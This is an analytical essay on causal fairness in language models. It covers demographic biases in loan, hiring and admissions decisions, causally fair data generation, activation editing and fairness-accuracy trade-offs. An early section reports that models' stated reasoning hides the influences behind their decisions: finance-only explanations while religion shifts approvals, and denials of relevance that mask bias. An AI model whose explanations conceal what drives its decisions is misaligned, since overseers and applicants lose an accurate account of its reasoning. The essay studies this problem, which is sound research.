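They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or other details associated with Black people, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. These models did not cite gender or race often enough to pass the threshold. All the unmentioned gender biases in the three tasks favoured women, and all those involving race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The search also found features that a list of protected attributes would not include. For example, both Gemma models preferred loan applications written in a formal tone.

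Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one because of the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other because the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A lender may consider debt, so each explanation would look acceptable by itself. This is a problem for the rule that one "explaining" variable anywhere on a path justifies the whole path. Religion changed how much weight the reasoning gave to the same debt, and that influence remains forbidden even though the explanations mention only finances.

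Over 2,500 such pairs, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs with different decisions. The 12.4% is hard to interpret because Claude answered each version only once, and some decisions would have differed anyway. Suppose 250 pairs had different decisions, 171 in favour of the minority religion and 79 against. The difference of 92 pairs produces the 3.7-point gap, but the other 158 may have nothing to do with religion, and reasoning that didn't mention it would then be accurate. Claude would have cited religion in 31 pairs, too few to account for the 92. If 750 pairs had different decisions, it would have cited religion in 93, which could include all 92. Running each version many times would show which decisions depend on religion.

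A mention is not a reliable sign of influence either. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up race and gender far more often than the other models. It mentioned one feature related to race in 67.5% of its answers to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it often added that the applicant's background was irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a denial as a mention, so their method does not flag the feature even if it changes the decision. Their results therefore show few unmentioned biases for Grok, but it may have as many biases as the other models.

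Sometimes the stereotype appears openly in the reasoning. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in six models, examined reasoning that led to stereotyped answers. In 34.2% of cases, at least one step cited a supposed statistical fact about the group. One prompt began with a Muslim man carrying a backpack into a shop, and the model reasoned from news reports about what was "statistically plausible". Monitoring the reasoning could catch these cases, but finding the rest would require another method.

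Writing out the reasoning does not reliably reduce bias. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) concludes that it resolves some biases but creates more. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found that it did not reduce the gender bias encoded in the internal activations of two 32-billion-parameter models, one of which was trained specifically to reason.

*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) compared models' reasoning with the code they wrote for tasks such as medical decisions. Biased reasoning was much more likely to precede biased code, but reasoning that looked unbiased sometimes preceded it too. Another language model judged the reasoning and agreed with human readers only 82% of the time, so some of these exceptions may be labeling errors. The reasoning and the code may also share a cause, since a prompt that invites a stereotype could affect each separately.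 To test whether the reasoning itself makes the code biased, researchers could give a model the same prompt twice, once with biased reasoning it wrote earlier and once with unbiased reasoning it wrote earlier, and compare the resulting programs.

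## Can unfair effects be removed while permitted ones are kept?

An auditor who finds that a model disadvantages women through several causal paths may want to block only some of them. Okanović and colleagues designed a method for doing this when a language model generates fictional people. In their example, an analyst needs applicants to test an employment-support service. The analyst takes each applicant's sex and age from the American Community Survey and asks a model for a story that mentions the person's education, employment and annual salary. The analyst allows sex to affect employment and salary through education, but not directly.

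The model supplies three equations here, and education and employment are outputs that also mediate the effect on salary. Copying the survey would reproduce the direct effects, while equalising men's and women's salaries would also erase the differences the analyst wants to keep.

### From a request to a story

The method, causally fair generation, has five steps:

1. A language model reads the request and lists the attributes that it supplies (sex and age) and those that it asks for (education, employment and salary).
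2. A statistical program estimates from survey data how the requested attributes are distributed among people with the supplied ones.
3. The program takes a causal diagram from a library or has a language model propose one.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove and which variables to permit. The program changes the survey records accordingly and estimates the distribution again.
5. The program draws one complete record, such as a bachelor's degree, full-time work and a salary of $52,000, and puts it in the prompt. The model writes a story around these values and has to try again if it leaves one out.

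The model that writes the story therefore does not determine the applicant's income. This means the method needs good data on the relevant population but no access to the model's parameters.

### Keeping each person's rank

To change the records, the program goes through the attributes in causal order. For each attribute, it finds each woman's rank among comparable women and gives her the value at the same rank among comparable men.

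Suppose a 40-year-old woman has some college education but no degree, the median for women her age. She earns $44,000, more than 60% of women with the same age and education. (This example omits employment for brevity.) To remove every effect of sex, the analyst first assigns her the median education for men her age, say a bachelor's degree, and then a salary higher than those of 60% of men her age with that degree, say $60,000. If the analyst permits the effect of sex through education, she keeps her own education, and her salary rises only to the 60% mark among men her age with some college, say $50,000.

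For the woman of 30 in the invented company, the procedure gives 9 years of experience and a score of 69, as the structural equations did. The results agree because chance is added to the other terms in those equations. In general, nobody can check whether people would keep their rank. When the analyst removes all effects, whether they would hardly matters for a fictional population, because the women's new records have the same distribution as the men's regardless of which woman receives which record. It matters when the permitted variables fail the backward closure condition.

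### What the theorem guarantees

Let P* be the distribution after the program has removed all effects of sex, y the whole record of education, employment and salary, and z the person's age. Okanović and colleagues prove that

P*(y | women, z) = P*(y | men, z) = P(y | men, z)

The program runs every equation with sex set to male, so a woman receives the record she would have had as a man. If sex has no hidden common cause with the other attributes, the new records of women of a given age have the same distribution as the actual records of men of that age.

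A story about a 40-year-old woman uses a record drawn from 40-year-old men. Making women the reference group would close the gap equally well but would give everyone women's salaries, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either choice. The theorem also covers only comparisons between people of the same age. If the women are younger on average, they will still earn less overall unless the analyst removes the spurious effect too.

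### Asking for sex when the salary is known

A user can also supply the effects in a prompt and ask the model for the cause. For example, the user might describe a 40-year-old applicant with a bachelor's degree, a full-time job and a salary of $52,000, and ask the model to add the person's sex.

Suppose half of all 40-year-olds are women, and 10% of the women and 20% of the men fit this description. One third of the people who fit it are then women. After the program has removed all effects of sex, the share is

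P*(women | z, y) = P(women | z) · P(y | men, z) / (P(women | z) · P(y | men, z) + P(men | z) · P(y | men, z)) = P(women | z)

The factor P(y | men, z) cancels, so half of the fictional applicants at every salary are women. This is reasonable for fictional applicants, but it would be a poor way to guess a real applicant's sex.

Requests that mix the two directions are harder to handle. If a user supplies a real woman's education and asks for her employment and salary, her education may already reflect the effects of her sex. Okanović and colleagues suggest overwriting her education with the adjusted value. An analyst creating test data can do that, but an employer can't overwrite a real applicant's degree, so the method doesn't extend to judging applicants.

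### How well the removal works

The researchers tested four open models, from Qwen3-4B to Gemma 4-31B, on the same three surveys that Plečko used to study the models' assumed causes. They added Census-Synth, a population of 8,192 people generated from equations they wrote. One of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, also read all the stories and recorded the attributes, so annotation errors could again affect the results.

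They first checked whether the method could reproduce the populations' gaps without removing any effects. With Llama 3-8B, the method's error in the final outcome gap averaged 0.63 percentage points, compared with 4.14 for a plain prompt. When the prompt stated the correct probabilities but left the model to choose the values, the error was 12.42 points. This fits the earlier finding that models can describe distributions they cannot sample from.

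The table shows the results of removing effects. The figures are average absolute values in percentage points. The columns without permitted paths cover the final outcome in all four populations, while those with education permitted cover only salary in Census-Synth.

| Removed | Measured | No path permitted: before | After | Education permitted: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 6.82 | 1.32 | 6.65 | 2.25 |
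| Indirect | Indirect | 2.62 | 0.97 | 6.96 | 7.26 |
| Spurious | Spurious | 2.98 | 0.08 | 4.34 | 0.05 |
| All three | Whole gap | 6.56 | 0.54 | 9.27 | 4.15 |

When no paths were permitted and all three effects were removed, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 comparisons (five outcomes for each of four models). A small gap could still remain in any of them. With two groups of 4,096 people and an outcome rate of 40%, the interval extends about 2 percentage points either way, so the test would usually miss a gap of one point.

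The program chooses the values and the models only write them down, so the four models are also not four independent tests. When the researchers used the method to reproduce the populations' gaps and requested only the protected attribute (race or sex, depending on the population), the smallest and largest models had the same average errors, to two decimal places, on all eight measures. This agreement is good evidence that the models follow the instructions, but little evidence about their own biases. The researchers used a single generation seed, so the intervals do not show how much the results would vary if they repeated the whole process.

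The results with education permitted are less convincing. The direct path from sex to salary bypasses education, so removing unfair effects should have brought the direct effect to zero, but a third of it remained. The indirect effect should have shrunk, because the path from sex through employment alone was still forbidden and disadvantages women in this population. Instead, it rose slightly. Okanović and colleagues note that a large remaining indirect effect is consistent with permitting education, but the same figure could also arise if the program had removed none of the indirect effect.

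In the stories generated after removing everything except the permitted paths, the total gap fell by more than half, leaving 4.15 points. The researchers could use Census-Synth's equations to calculate exactly how large the permitted effect should be and compare it with the remaining gap. Until someone does this, there is good evidence that all effects can be removed together, but little that some can be removed while others are kept.

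### What the model still makes up

The program controls only the attributes in the record. One of the published stories is about Martha, who is aged 60 to 74, has some college education, works part-time and earns less than $25,000. The model added that she enjoys gardening and is a library assistant, a role that "brings her great joy". It also wrote that her salary is low because of her limited hours.

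A single story cannot show bias, because the model might have written much the same story about a man with the same record. But the model could make the woman a library assistant and the man a security guard in every such pair of stories without changing any of the measured effects. In the Bocconi experiment on generated résumés, a classifier could still identify the intended gender from the wording after the researchers removed names and pronouns. An analyst could check for such differences by having the model write up each record twice, once for a man and once for a woman, and comparing the jobs, hobbies and tone it adds.

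### Where does the diagram come from?

The user has to supply a causal diagram or accept one that a language model proposes. Okanović and colleagues tested five models on twelve cases, such as hiring, lending and insurance. Each model received the protected attribute and an unordered list of the other variables, and had to identify the confounders and put the rest in causal order. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reproduced the reference diagram exactly in 85% of attempts, Gemma 4-31B in 60% and Llama 3-8B in 12%.

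People produced ten of the twelve reference diagrams by revising drafts written with the help of language models, so agreement with the diagrams may partly reflect assumptions that the models share. Astra's errors were also defensible. In the salary case, it placed type of employer before weekly hours, while the reference had hours first. People may choose an employer that suits the hours they can work, or the employer may set their hours.

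This difference does not matter if the analyst removes every effect on salary. But if the analyst wants to permit hours, backward closure requires permitting education as well under the reference diagram. Under Astra's diagram, it also requires permitting the type of employer, so more of the gap remains.

Confusing a confounder with a mediator can do more harm. The FairMind analysis that treated "relationship" as a confounder attributed almost the whole income gap in the census data to spurious effects. Removing all direct and indirect effects of gender according to that analysis's diagram would reduce the 17.4-point gap by only about half a point.

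Models that propose individual arrows can make other mistakes. In *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, Zanna and Sano (2026) generated data from a known diagram with 15 variables and 28 arrows, based on the same census data. Sex and race affected income directly, but age did not. When they asked GPT-4 about every pair of variables, it proposed 69 arrows, about a third of them correct. One false arrow ran from age to income.

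Their own method combines GPT-4's answers with statistical associations in the data to choose which pairs to ask about next. It proposed only 17 arrows, of which about 13 were correct. It found both direct effects and did not add the false arrow from age, but it missed more than half of the true arrows. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), the researchers tuned the method's settings over 200 trials per dataset by comparing its output with the true diagram. An auditor has no true diagram to compare against, so would probably get worse results.

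A false arrow in the causal graph can lead an auditor to see discrimination where there is none, and a missing arrow can hide real discrimination. Zanna and Sano also found that a summary measure of total bias could come close to the correct value even when the paths behind it were wrong. Okanović and colleagues reduce the risk of missing arrows by using a template that includes every arrow the causal order allows. An unnecessary arrow does little harm in this template, since the data can show that its effect is near zero. The template cannot correct a variable placed in the wrong role or reveal a hidden common cause.

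### Editing the model instead

An employer whose model judges real résumés needs another approach. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed information about race and gender from models' activations. They had the models decide whether to interview applicants for information technology jobs, using real résumés on which they varied the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

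With short prompts, these instructions seemed to work, and racial gaps in the open models' interview rates stayed at or below about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added Meta's name, its office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompts. Mistral Small 24B now favoured Black applicants by 11 points, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so by 6 to 9 points. The gender gaps favoured women and were generally smaller. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

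To edit a model, the researchers ran it on a separate set of invented scenarios and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1. During screening, they replaced each activation v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v extends along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If these averages are 3 for texts about men and 1 for texts about women, the edit sets the value along u to 2 for every text and leaves all other directions unchanged. The researchers applied this edit for race and gender at every token and in every layer.

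In the four edited open models, the gaps fell below 2.5 points and usually below 1. The edit also worked on résumés that omitted names but mentioned an alumni group. Before the edit, models preferred applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

The edit's side effects varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B but by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. With the realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can explain at most 12 of these 13.5 points. No average gap in the study was larger than 12 points. Closing a racial gap of that size by raising the lower group would add 6 points to the average, and closing an equally large gender gap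 would add another 6. The edit must therefore also have made the model more lenient in general.

### Does the edit spare permitted paths?

Removing gender from a model's activations probably preserves some permitted effects, but the auditor has little choice about which. Years of experience remain on the résumé, and the scenarios used to find the directions varied the person's demographic details rather than their qualifications. If the invented company's model rewards only experience, removing gender should change nothing, and the whole 12-point gap would remain. That result suits an auditor who permits experience, but an auditor who forbids the part of the experience gap that earlier employers caused would need another method.

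The edit also cannot remove forbidden uses of an attribute while keeping permitted ones. In the multiple sclerosis example, setting gender to the midpoint everywhere would affect both the diagnosis and the weight given to a patient's pain.

MMLU and the average acceptance rate do not measure whether the edited models still give qualifications the same weight. An auditor could test this by adding three years of experience to each résumé and comparing how much the interview rate changes in the original and edited models. Repeating the test with stronger and weaker colleges would show whether the edit removes only the racial signal of a college or also its relevance to the job.

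### What does removing a path cost?

Removing an effect can make a prediction less accurate. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* measures this cost for each path with the path-specific excess loss:

excess loss = E[L(Ŷ′, Y)] − E[L(Ŷ, Y)]

L measures error, Ŷ is the best predictor before removing the effect, and Ŷ′ is the best predictor after removing it. Effects that the analyst keeps must be as large in the predictions as in the real outcome.

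Suppose a program predicts supervisors' ratings of employees who are all the same age, half of them men. The men average ten years of experience and the women eight, with a standard deviation of three years in each group. Each year adds three points to the rating, and men receive four extra points regardless of experience. The gap in ratings is therefore 10 points. For linear predictors, the increase in average squared error is:

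| Order of removal | Cost of removing the direct effect | Cost of removing the indirect effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect first | 4 | 102 | 106 |
| Indirect effect first | 16 | 90 | 106 |
| Average | 10 | 96 | 106 |

In general, removing the direct effect first increases the mean squared error by α²/4, and then removing the indirect effect increases it by a further β²γ²/4 + αβγ/2 + γ²σ². Here α is the direct effect (4), β the difference in experience (2), γ the value of a year of experience (3) and σ the standard deviation of experience (3). The formulas in the paper's linear example differ because its predictors have no constant term and one product is half as large as it should be.

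The paper averages over the possible orders of removal and divides the reduction in the gap by the added error. Removing the direct effect narrows the gap by 4 points and adds 10 units of error, a reduction of 0.4 points per unit. Removing the indirect effect narrows it by 6 points but adds 96 units, or 0.06 points per unit. An employer with a limited tolerance for error should therefore remove the direct effect first.

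Removing the indirect effect causes such a large loss because the program has to stop using experience altogether, even to compare one woman with another. A program that measured experience relative to the average for the employee's gender would close the whole gap with a loss of only 25. But it would give a woman six more points than a man with the same experience, and the causal constraints forbid that direct effect. The rank-preserving adjustment makes a similar correction to the record itself, which is harmless for a fictional applicant but would be contentious for a real one.

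Plečko and Bareinboim apply the measure to salaries in 2018 census data. Removing the indirect effect of gender reduced accuracy the most, while removing the direct effect reduced the gender gap most relative to the accuracy lost. For predictions of reoffending in the COMPAS data, removing the indirect effect of race reduced a standard measure of accuracy by about 12% and the racial gap by 5 points. Removing the spurious effect reduced the accuracy measure by 6% and the gap by 3 points. They conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension when one considers causal effects.

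However, accuracy here means agreement with the recorded outcome, which may be unfair. If the four extra points for men come from prejudiced supervisors, the accuracy lost by removing the direct effect only measures how much less closely the program reproduces their prejudice. The same applies to census salaries, which may reflect pay discrimination. According to *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, the European Court of Justice has in some rulings accepted a loss of accuracy as a justification for using a variable. An employer who makes that argument should also have to show that the outcome being predicted is a fair measure of the work.
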